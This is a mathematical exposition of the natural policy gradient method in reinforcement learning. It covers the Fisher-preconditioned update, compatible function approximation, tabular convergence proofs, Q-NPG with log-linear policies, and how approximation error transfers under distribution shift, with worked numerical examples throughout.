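$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+\eta\,F_t^\dagger\,\nabla_\theta V^{(t)}(\rho).$$

$V^{(t)}$ is the value function of the policy $\pi^{(t)}$ after $t$ updates, and $F_t$ is the Fisher matrix at that policy's parameters. The update uses the pseudoinverse because $F$ can be singular. Under a softmax, for instance, adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Rescaling the parameter multiplies $F$ by $c^2$, and its inverse cancels the $c^2$ that distorted the plain step.

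Kakade's two-state experiment, whose objective is the average reward per step, shows the effect of the correction. In each state, one action stays there and one crosses to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 1 in state $i$ and 2 in state $j$, and crossing gives 0. The initial policy spends 80% of its time in $i$. Plain gradient ascent learns faster in the state it visits more, so the probability of staying rises faster in $i$ than in $j$. This reduces the time spent in $j$, which slows learning there further. The share of time in $j$ falls from 0.2 to about $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays at 1 for a very long time. NPG reaches the optimal policy about $10^7$ times sooner.

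Kakade pointed out that NPG need not converge as fast near a maximum as second-order methods do, because the Fisher matrix is not the matrix of second derivatives of the value.

### Fitting advantages with the score function

Consider predicting the advantage of each action as a linear function of its score, $w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, with the weights $w$ chosen to minimise the average squared error on the current policy's own states and actions:

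$$L(w)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\big(A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)-w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$F_\rho(\theta)\,w=\mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho).$$

The second equality is the policy gradient theorem. The minimum-norm minimiser is therefore $w_\star=(1-\gamma)F_\rho(\theta)^\dagger\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$, which is the NPG direction up to the factor $1-\gamma$.

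The regression predates the natural policy gradient. Sutton and colleagues wanted a learned function $f_w(s,a)$ that could replace the unknown action values in the policy gradient formula without biasing it. They called $f_w$ compatible with the policy if its gradient with respect to $w$ equals the score function, which $f_w=w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ satisfies. At the least-squares solution, the errors $Q-f_w$ are uncorrelated with the score, so replacing $Q$ with $f_w$ leaves the policy gradient exact even if $f_w$ approximates $Q$ poorly. Because the score averages to zero in every state, $f_w$ does too, so it can capture only how actions compare within a state. For the same reason, fitting $Q$ and fitting $A$ give the same weights. Kakade later showed that these weights are the natural gradient.

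The two-state problem with one shared parameter shows what the regression does when it cannot fit. Take the policy that plays R with probability 0.2 in both states. In $s_L$ the advantage of R is 0.66 below that of L, and in $s_R$ it is 0.84 above. The policy spends 76% of its time in $s_L$ and 24% in $s_R$. One weight has to stand for both differences, and least squares returns their average weighted by visits:

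$$w_\star=0.76\times(-0.66)+0.24\times0.84=-0.30.$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma=0.2$ gives −1.5, which is also the slope of $V(p)=2.3-3.9p+6p^2$ at $p=0.2$. The remaining squared error is about 0.066. Like the plain gradient, NPG in this class has its stationary point at $p=0.325$ and moves toward "always L" below it. Preconditioning changes how fast the policy moves, but the shared parameter still hides the advantage of R in the right-hand state.

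Computing $F^\dagger\nabla V$ directly requires estimates of both $F$ and $\nabla V$, and inverting the estimate of $F$ can amplify its errors. The regression needs only a weight vector $w$ whose squared error is close to the minimum, so standard results on least squares from samples bound the excess error. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ along $w$ changes $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ by $\eta\,w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is $\eta$ times the predicted advantage. The performance difference lemma expresses the optimality gap in terms of true advantages, so the difference between true and predicted advantages, which is the fitting error, enters the bound as an additive term.

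### The multiplicative update

With a tabular softmax the regression has no error. The score has one component for each state-action pair, and

$$w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=w_{s,a}-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,w_{s,a'}.$$

If $w$ is the table of advantages, the sum on the right is zero and the prediction is exact. Other exact solutions differ from this one only by a constant in each state, which the softmax ignores. The update is therefore

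$$\pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)=\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta A^{(t)}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The cancellation is visible in the formulas. The gradient entry is $d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, and the block of $F$ for state $s$ is $d(s)\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)$, which turns the vector of advantages into exactly $d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$. Inverting the block removes both factors. Since $V(s)$ is the same for every action, $Q$ can replace $A$ in the exponent.

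The one-state problem of Mei and colleagues, with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, is small enough to work by hand. We start from their unfavourable probabilities (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), treat the problem as a single decision so that $\gamma=0$, and use $\eta=5$.

| | Best action | Second-best | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.149 |
| Advantage | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 | |
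| Multiplier $e^{5A}$ | 70.5 | 42.7 | 0.783 | |
| After one update | 0.197 | 0.597 | 0.206 | 0.755 |
| Advantage | 0.245 | 0.145 | −0.655 | |
| Multiplier $e^{5A}$ | 3.40 | 2.06 | 0.038 | |
| After two updates | 0.351 | 0.645 | 0.004 | 0.932 |

In each update, $Z$ is the sum of the products of probability and multiplier. It is 3.58 in the first update and 1.91 in the second. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the new probabilities.

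The second-best action still becomes the most probable at first, because it started five times as probable as the best one. But every update multiplies the ratio of the best to the second-best by $e^{5\times0.1}\approx1.65$, whatever the current probabilities are. The best action overtakes the second-best on the fourth update and is more than 99 times as probable after 13. With a step size of 0.5, reaching that ratio takes 125 updates. Plain softmax ascent needed thousands of updates from this start. Its initial gradient is 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best, so it first raises the second-best action's score more than four times as fast as the best action's.

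The multiplicative update also solves a small optimisation problem in each state:

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{(t)}(s,a)-\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi^{(t)}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term favours actions with high current value, and the second penalises moving away from the current policy. This is mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that measure movement by a divergence instead of squared distance. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, use the equivalence to carry results between the two literatures. The same formula appears as the multiplicative weights algorithm in online learning, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily. Here each state has its own learner, whose payoffs change because the policy changes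 in other states. Online learning guarantees hold for arbitrary payoffs, so they apply even though the overall objective is not concave.

As the step size grows, the penalty disappears and the update approaches policy iteration, which switches to the best-looking action in each state. Kakade proved a version of this for log-linear policies, showing that an infinitely long natural-gradient step leads to the actions that the fitted function ranks highest. A plain gradient step of infinite length leads to actions ranked above average, but not necessarily highest. In Kakade's Tetris experiment, greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then got drastically worse. NPG with the same features, such as column heights and the number of holes, improved somewhat more slowly but did not collapse. Plain gradient ascent did poorly on the full board and matched NPG only on a smaller one, after many more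 updates.

### The exact-gradient bound

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that tabular NPG, started from the uniform policy and run with exact gradients and any step size $\eta>0$, satisfies

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{(T)}(\rho)\le\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta\,T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T}.$$

If $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$, the first term is no larger than the second, and $T=2/\big((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon\big)$ updates reduce the gap to at most $\epsilon$. Below, $d^\star$ is the optimal policy's visitation distribution from $\rho$, and $\mathrm{KL}_s$ is the KL divergence between two policies' action distributions in state $s$.

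1. The normaliser satisfies $\log Z_t(s)\ge0$. It is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which is at least the average of the exponents (Jensen's inequality), and the advantages average to zero under $\pi^{(t)}$.
2. The update rule can be solved for the advantage: $\frac{A^{(t)}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)\,Z_t(s)}{\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)}$.
3. Apply the performance difference lemma to consecutive policies, starting from any distribution $\mu$, and substitute step 2. The improvement equals $\frac1\eta$ times the average of $\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^{(t+1)}\|\pi^{(t)})+\log Z_t(s)$ over the states that the new policy visits. The divergence is non-negative, and the new policy's visitation distribution is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu$, so
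$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\log Z_t(s)\le\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\big(V^{(t+1)}(\mu)-V^{(t)}(\mu)\big).$$
The left side is at least zero by step 1, so the value never falls.
4. Apply the lemma again, now with the optimal policy against $\pi^{(t)}$, and substitute step 2:
$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star}\Big[\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^\star\|\pi^{(t)})-\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^\star\|\pi^{(t+1)})+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$
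5. Step 3 holds for every $\mu$, so choose $\mu=d^\star$. This bounds the $\log Z_t$ term in step 4 by $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(V^{(t+1)}(d^\star)-V^{(t)}(d^\star)\big)$.
6. Add up step 4 over the $T$ updates. The divergences telescope, leaving at most the initial one, which is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ because the initial policy is uniform. The values also telescope, leaving at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by $T$ bounds the average gap, and the gap never increases, so the last policy is at least as good as the average.

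The mismatch coefficient $D$ entered the proof for projected gradient ascent because the plain gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. The NPG update in a state depends only on the advantages there, so step 4 can average over $d^\star$ directly and no ratio of distributions appears. The bound also does not depend on the number of states, because every quantity in the proof is an average over states rather than a sum or a vector norm. The number of actions enters only through $\log|\mathcal A|$, and a large enough step size makes that term negligible.

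The chain with $H=20$ shows how much this depends on exact advantages. The gradient is almost zero at the policy that moves right with probability ¼ in every state. But the exact advantage of moving right in the last state before the reward is about 13.6, and the first NPG update uses it. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.75, a tenth of the optimal value, within 1,176 updates. An agent that estimated its advantages by running its policy would have essentially no data from the states where the advantages are large, so coverage would matter again.

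Earlier analyses of the same update, by Even-Dar and colleagues in 2009 and by Geist and colleagues in 2019, gave slower rates. The dependence on $1/\epsilon$ cannot be improved for every step size. Barua and Khodadadian study problems that last a fixed number of steps $H$, with step size $1/H$. They construct instances on which exact NPG needs at least $H^2\log|\mathcal A|/(128\,\epsilon)$ updates, which matches the known upper bound up to a constant. (The same paper shows that tabular NPG with samples comes close to the smallest possible number of samples.)

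A single decision between two actions shows why such a limit exists. If their rewards differ by $\delta$, NPG started from the uniform policy plays the worse action with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta\delta T})$ after $T$ updates. When $\delta=1/(\eta T)$, the expected gap to the optimal reward is about $0.27/(\eta T)$. So for every $T$ there is a problem on which the gap is still of order $1/T$, even though the gap on any fixed problem eventually shrinks exponentially.

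Growing step sizes remove this limit. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, prove that

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}$$

updates are enough to bring the gap below $\epsilon$ from every starting state. Their update adds $\alpha_tQ^{(t)}$ to the parameters, with $\alpha_0=\log|\mathcal A|$ and $\alpha_t=2^{t-1}\log|\mathcal A|$ afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this is about 1,400 updates, compared with 200,000 from the 2019 bound. Earlier analyses with similarly fast rates added regularisation, chose step sizes by watching the run, or depended on the starting distribution.

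Nanda and Chen start from the fact that the parameters after $t$ updates are a weighted sum of all the action-value tables so far. The current policy therefore maximizes the expected value under a weighted average of those tables plus an entropy bonus that shrinks as the total weight grows. Doubling the step size at each update gives the newest table half of the total weight. Each update improves the value of every state-action pair, and discounting then shrinks the error of the averaged table by the factor $1-(1-\gamma)/2$, apart from a term due to the entropy bonus. The proof uses only action values and no gradients.

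### NPG and Q-NPG for log-linear and neural policies

When a policy has fewer parameters than state-action pairs, the regression generally cannot fit the advantages exactly. For the log-linear class, the score function is the feature vector minus its average under the current policy:

$$\bar\phi_{s,a}=\phi_{s,a}-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\phi_{s,a'}\big].$$

Agarwal and colleagues analyse two algorithms that use the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta w$ but fit $w$ differently. The step size $\eta$ absorbs the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. All expectations are over the states and actions of the current policy.

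| | Log-linear policy | Neural softmax policy |
|---|---|---|
| NPG minimises | $\mathbb E\big[(A-w\cdot\bar\phi_{s,a})^2\big]$ | $\mathbb E\big[(A-w\cdot g_\theta(s,a))^2\big]$ |
| Q-NPG minimises | $\mathbb E\big[(Q-w\cdot\phi_{s,a})^2\big]$ | $\mathbb E\big[(Q-w\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,a))^2\big]$ |

In the neural case, $f_\theta$ is the network's score for an action, and $g_\theta(s,a)$ is its gradient minus the average gradient under the current policy. The features of a neural policy are gradients of the network, so they change with every update, while those of a log-linear policy are fixed. In both cases the algorithm stores only the current parameters. Older methods such as conservative policy iteration also change the policy gradually, but they add a policy to a mixture at every step.

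NPG centres its features because it fits advantages, which average to zero in each state. Q-NPG fits action values, which do not, so it leaves the features uncentred. For a log-linear policy, the new policy in both algorithms is proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)\exp(\eta\,w\cdot\phi_{s,a})$. Using the centred features $\bar\phi$ in the exponent would give the same policy, because it would shift the exponent by the same amount for every action in a state. Centring therefore affects only the fit, and if the fit is exact, the two algorithms produce the same policies.

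When the fit is not exact, NPG and Q-NPG can move in opposite directions. In the shared-parameter class at $p=0.2$, the only feature is 1 for R and 0 for L. NPG gives $w=-0.30$ and moves toward L. Q-NPG predicts $w$ for R and 0 for L, so its best $w$ is the average action value of R over the visited states, 1.55, and it moves toward R. If the feature is instead 1 for L and 0 for R, the policy class is the same, but Q-NPG fits the average action value of L, 1.85, and moves toward L.

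The uncentred regression has to account for the overall level of the action values, and in this example the level swamps the difference between the actions. NPG moves the same way under either coding. A second feature that equals 1 for both actions has no effect on the policy, but it lets Q-NPG fit the level separately. The weight on the first feature becomes $1.55-1.85=-0.30$, the same as NPG's. (The match is exact here because the policy plays R with the same probability in both states.)

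### The regret lemma

The tabular proof relied on exact advantages in step 2. Agarwal and colleagues' regret lemma replaces that step with one that allows any update direction. The lemma assumes that the initial policy is uniform, that the updates have the form $\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+\eta\,w^{(t)}$ with $\|w^{(t)}\|_2\le W$, and that $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$ for every state and action, meaning that its gradients at two parameter vectors differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the vectors. A tabular softmax has $\beta=1$, and a log-linear policy whose feature vectors have length at most $B$ has $\beta=B^2$.

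Let $\pi^\star$ be any comparator policy, not necessarily optimal and not necessarily in the class, and let $d^\star$ be its visitation distribution from $\rho$. Write $\hat A^{(t)}(s,a)=w^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)$ for the advantage that the update direction predicts. The average error of these predictions on the comparator's states and actions is

$$\mathrm{err}_t=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star,\;a\sim\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[A^{(t)}(s,a)-\hat A^{(t)}(s,a)\Big].$$

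The lemma states that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\min_{t<T}\Big\{V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\Big\}\le\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{err}_t+\frac{\eta\,\beta\,W^2}{2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta\,T}.$$

The proof tracks $K_t=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star}\,\mathrm{KL}_s(\pi^\star\|\pi^{(t)})$, the average divergence from the comparator to the current policy.

1. A $\beta$-smooth function lies above its tangent minus $\beta/2$ times the squared distance moved. One update moves the parameters by $\eta w^{(t)}$, so
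$$\log\frac{\pi^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)}{\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)}\ge\eta\,w^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)-\frac{\eta^2\beta W^2}{2}.$$
2. Average both sides over the comparator's states and actions. The left side becomes $K_t-K_{t+1}$, because the terms in $\log\pi^\star$ cancel.
3. By the definition of $\mathrm{err}_t$, the average of $w^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}$ equals the average true advantage minus $\mathrm{err}_t$. The performance difference lemma says that the average true advantage is $1-\gamma$ times the optimality gap.
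4. Rearranging gives a bound for a single update:
$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{K_t-K_{t+1}}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\beta W^2}{2}+\mathrm{err}_t\right).$$
5. Average over $t=0,\dots,T-1$. The differences $K_t-K_{t+1}$ add up to at most $K_0\le\log|\mathcal A|$, and the smallest gap is at most the average gap.

The step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/(\beta W^2T)}$ balances the last two terms, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ then bounds the smallest gap by

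$$\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{err}_t.$$

The proof uses only the length of $w^{(t)}$, so the inequality holds whether the direction comes from an exact regression, a few noisy samples or a partly trained neural network. A poor direction affects the bound only through $\mathrm{err}_t$. Later bounds for sampled, log-linear and neural versions of NPG can therefore start from this lemma, and they differ mainly in how they control $\mathrm{err}_t$.

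The shared-parameter example at $p=0.2$ shows how the terms of the bound add up for a single update, with "always R" as the comparator. The policy's value is 1.76 and the comparator's is 4.4, a gap of 2.64. Multiplying the gap by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.528. The NPG direction of −0.30 predicts an advantage of −0.24 for R in both states. This prediction is too low by an average of 0.768 over the comparator's visits, and $0.528=-0.24+0.768$. The update increases the divergence to the comparator, and the bound stays valid only because $\mathrm{err}_t$ is large.

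Fitting errors can also help. The two Q-NPG directions for the same policy, 1.55 toward R and 1.85 toward L, give errors of −0.71 and 2.01. The lemma keeps the sign of $\mathrm{err}_t$, whereas a squared error would not distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones.

With arbitrary directions, the optimisation term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, which is slower than the $1/T$ of the tabular theorem. The tabular proof could bound $\log Z_t$ using the improvement in value, because exact NPG never makes the policy worse. An arbitrary direction can make it worse, so the lemma uses smoothness instead, which adds $\eta\beta W^2/2$ at every update. For the same reason, its guarantee is for the best policy of the run, not the last. Agarwal and colleagues expected that a faster rate would need stronger conditions on the errors at each update.

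The length bound $W$ can also make the lemma's guarantee depend on the size of the state space. With a tabular softmax and exact advantages, $\mathrm{err}_t=0$, but $w^{(t)}$ is the whole table of advantages, whose length can be as large as $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}/(1-\gamma)$. Applied directly, the lemma then requires about $2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\log|\mathcal A|/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$ updates, while the tabular theorem has no dependence on $|\mathcal S|$. The lemma is useful for policies with few parameters, where $W$ need not grow with the number of states. For these policies, the main difficulty is that $\mathrm{err}_t$ is an average over the comparator's states and actions, while the regression minimises error over the current policy's states and actions.

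## Estimation error, approximation error and the change of distribution

The weights that NPG fits can mispredict the comparator's advantages because the samples are finite or because the features are limited. Agarwal and colleagues treat these two sources of error separately when they bound $\mathrm{err}_t$, because the change from the current policy's distribution to the comparator's affects them very differently.

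### Excess risk, approximation error, transfer error and κ

Take Q-NPG with a log-linear policy. Each run starts from a state-action pair drawn from a distribution $\nu$ and then follows the current policy. Call the resulting visitation distribution over state-action pairs $\nu_t$. As with states, $\nu_t\ge(1-\gamma)\,\nu$. For any distribution $\upsilon$ over pairs, the squared error of a weight vector $w$ is

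$$L_t(w;\upsilon)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\upsilon}\Big[\big(Q^{(t)}(s,a)-w\cdot\phi_{s,a}\big)^2\Big].$$

Let $w_\star^{(t)}$ minimise $L_t(w;\nu_t)$ over all vectors of norm at most $W$, and let $w^{(t)}$ be the vector the algorithm computes from samples. Under the target distribution $\nu^\star$, the state follows the comparator's visitation distribution $d^\star$ and the action is uniformly random. Three of the four error quantities are upper bounds that must hold at every update, in expectation over the samples.

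| Quantity | Upper bound on the expected value of | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk $\epsilon_{\rm stat}$ | $L_t(w^{(t)};\nu_t)-L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu_t)$ | goes to zero |
| Approximation error $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$ | $L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu_t)$ | none |
| Transfer error $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ | $L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu^\star)$ | none |

As in supervised learning, excess risk and approximation error add up to the loss on the training distribution. Transfer error is the error of the weights that define the approximation error, $w_\star^{(t)}$, on the comparator's states. Since $w_\star^{(t)}$ is the best fit on the current policy's data, the transfer error can be larger than the smallest error that the features allow on the target distribution.

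The fourth quantity, the relative condition number, compares how strongly the two distributions exercise each direction in feature space:

$$\kappa=\sup_{w}\frac{\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}\big[(w\cdot\phi_{s,a})^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[(w\cdot\phi_{s,a})^2\big]}.$$

It depends only on the features and the two distributions, and the action values play no part in it.

### A problem with two states and one feature

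Let $\gamma=0$, so that every run is a single decision. There are two states, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The reward is 1 for $a_1$ in $x$ and for $a_2$ in $y$, and 0 otherwise. The only feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. Training starts in $x$ with probability 0.9 and in $y$ with probability 0.1, while the target distribution gives each state probability 0.5. Actions are uniform under both. Because $\gamma=0$, the data distribution $\nu_t$ is $\nu$ at every update, and $Q$ equals the reward.

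The weight $w$ is the predicted value of $a_1$ in both states, and the prediction for $a_2$ is always 0. Least squares therefore sets $w$ to the average reward of $a_1$ over the training data, which is 0.9.

| Pair | Share in training | Share in target | $Q$ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x,a_1$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| $x,a_2$ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y,a_1$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
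| $y,a_2$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the last column with the training shares gives $\epsilon_{\rm approx}=0.095$, and averaging it with the target shares gives $\epsilon_{\rm bias}=0.455$. The largest ratio of target share to training share is $0.25/0.05=5$, and the error grows by nearly as much, a factor of 4.8, because almost all of it is in the state that training rarely visits. The best weight for the target is 0.5, which still leaves an error of 0.375, so most of the transfer error comes from the feature. The remaining 0.08 comes from fitting the weight to the training shares instead of the target shares.

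By contrast, estimation error does not grow when the distribution changes in this example. Both distributions choose $a_1$ half the time, so the mean square of the feature is 0.5 under each, and $\kappa=1$. Suppose a small sample gives $w=0.8$ instead of 0.9. The excess risk is $0.5\times0.1^2=0.005$. On the target, the mean squared difference between the predictions with $w=0.8$ and $w=0.9$ is also 0.005, even though the target visits $y$ five times as often.

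### The bounds for Q-NPG

Suppose that every feature vector has length at most $B$ and $\kappa$ is finite. Starting from $\theta=0$ with step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/(B^2W^2T)}$, Q-NPG satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{t<T}\big\{V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{(t)}(\rho)\big\}\Big]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bigg(BW\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/T}+2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm stat}/(1-\gamma)}+2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\rm bias}}\bigg).$$

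This is Theorem 6.1 of Agarwal and colleagues. More updates reduce the first term, and more samples reduce the second. The third, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the error floor that remains after unlimited updates and samples. Since the comparator is arbitrary, the theorem gives a guarantee for each comparator, with its own $\kappa$ and $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$.

Corollary 6.1 restates the floor in terms of the approximation error, which refers only to data that the algorithm generates. The price is the density ratio:

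$$\text{floor}\le\sqrt{\max_{s,a}\frac{\nu^\star(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}\cdot\frac{4|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\rm approx}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

In the two-state problem, the best policy plays $a_1$ in $x$ and $a_2$ in $y$ and earns 1. A log-linear policy with this feature plays $a_1$ with the same probability $p$ in both states, so on the target it earns $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ for any $p$, and the true gap is 0.5 for every policy in the class. The floor in Theorem 6.1 is $2\sqrt{2\times0.455}\approx1.91$, and the corollary gives 1.95. Both bounds are vacuous because no gap in this problem can exceed 1.

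Distribution shift accounts for only part of this. The learned policy approaches "always $a_1$", which earns 0.9 on the training mixture of states, where the optimum is 1. On that mixture, transfer error equals approximation error, 0.095, and the floor is still 0.87, although the true gap is 0.1. On the target, the learned policy already matches the best policy in the class, but the floor against that policy is also 1.91, because with $\gamma=0$ the state distribution is the same for every policy and $\nu^\star$ does not depend on the comparator's actions.

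### How $\mathrm{err}_t$ splits

The proof starts by adding and subtracting the best fit. With $\pi^{(t)}$ the current policy,

$$\mathrm{err}_t=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^\star,\pi^\star}\Big[A^{(t)}-w_\star^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}\Big]}_{\text{bias part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^\star,\pi^\star}\Big[\big(w_\star^{(t)}-w^{(t)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}\Big]}_{\text{estimation part}}.$$

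**The bias part.** Write $g(s,a)=Q^{(t)}(s,a)-w_\star^{(t)}\cdot\phi_{s,a}$ for what the best fit leaves unexplained. Both the advantage and the score subtract an average over the current policy's actions, so the bias part equals

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star,\,a\sim\pi^\star}[g(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star,\,a\sim\pi^{(t)}}[g(s,a)].$$

The absolute value of the average of $g$ is at most the square root of the average of $g^2$. Any policy gives each action probability at most 1, which is $|\mathcal A|$ times the uniform probability, so the average of $g^2$ under either policy is at most $|\mathcal A|\,L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu^\star)$. The bias part is therefore at most $2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu^\star)}$. The target distribution has uniform actions because it has to cover both the comparator's actions and the current policy's.

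Most of the looseness in the example comes from this step. The comparator's average of $g$ is $\tfrac12(0.1+1)=0.55$, and subtracting the current policy's average adds $0.9p-0.5$. The bias part is therefore 0.50 at the uniform starting policy and approaches 0.95 as $p$ goes to 1. The proof bounds the absolute value of each average by $\sqrt{2\times0.455}\approx0.95$, which gives a total of 1.91.

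**The estimation part.** Let $\delta=w_\star^{(t)}-w^{(t)}$.

1. The same argument, with $\delta\cdot\phi$ in place of $g$, bounds the estimation part by $2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}[(\delta\cdot\phi)^2]}$.
2. By the definition of $\kappa$, $\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}[(\delta\cdot\phi)^2]\le\kappa\,\mathbb E_{\nu}[(\delta\cdot\phi)^2]$.
3. Since $\nu\le\nu_t/(1-\gamma)$, the right-hand side is at most $\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{\nu_t}[(\delta\cdot\phi)^2]$.
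4. Expanding the square around the minimiser gives
$$L_t(w^{(t)};\nu_t)-L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu_t)=\mathbb E_{\nu_t}\big[(\delta\cdot\phi)^2\big]+\big(w^{(t)}-w_\star^{(t)}\big)\cdot\nabla_wL_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu_t).$$
The last term is non-negative, because $w_\star^{(t)}$ minimises a convex function over a convex set that also contains $w^{(t)}$. The mean squared difference in predictions is therefore at most the excess risk.

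Together, these steps bound the estimation part by $2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\kappa/(1-\gamma)}$ times the square root of the excess risk. Theorem 6.1 then follows by taking expectations, moving them inside the square roots (which are concave), and dividing by $1-\gamma$ as in the regret lemma.

Step 2 works because the difference between two linear predictions is itself linear. A linear function of $d$ features has $d$ degrees of freedom, and its mean square under any distribution follows from a $d\times d$ matrix. If it is small on data that exercise every direction, it is small everywhere that the features are of ordinary size. The residual $g$ has no such structure. It can be zero on a million states and large on one, and if the comparator spends its time in that one state, an average over the training data gives almost no warning. The only general inequality is the pointwise one,

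$$L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu^\star)\le\max_{s,a}\frac{\nu^\star(s,a)}{\nu_t(s,a)}\,L_t(w_\star^{(t)};\nu_t)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\frac{\nu^\star(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}\,\epsilon_{\rm approx},$$

and substituting it into Theorem 6.1 proves Corollary 6.1. Applied to $(w\cdot\phi)^2$, the pointwise inequality also shows that $\kappa$ never exceeds the density ratio.

### Whether a better regression would avoid the density ratio

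The factor multiplying approximation error might be a defect of least squares. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies this question for regression in general. Amortila et al. assume that some function in the class is within $\epsilon_\infty$ of the truth at every point, and show that even with infinite data, least squares can have a squared error of almost $C\epsilon_\infty^2$ on the test distribution, where $C$ is the density ratio.

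Their construction uses only two functions. One is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is always 0.01. The other is exact except in a region with 4% of the training data, where it is wrong by slightly less than 0.5. Its mean squared error on the training data is just below $0.04\times0.25=0.01$, so least squares selects it. If all the test data come from that region, the density ratio is 25 and the selected function's squared error is nearly 0.25, while the first function's is still 0.01.

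Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate function with every other candidate only at the points where the two differ by more than a threshold. A function then cannot offset large errors in one region with slightly better accuracy elsewhere. With unlimited data, the method's test error is of order $\epsilon_\infty^2$, whatever the density ratio.

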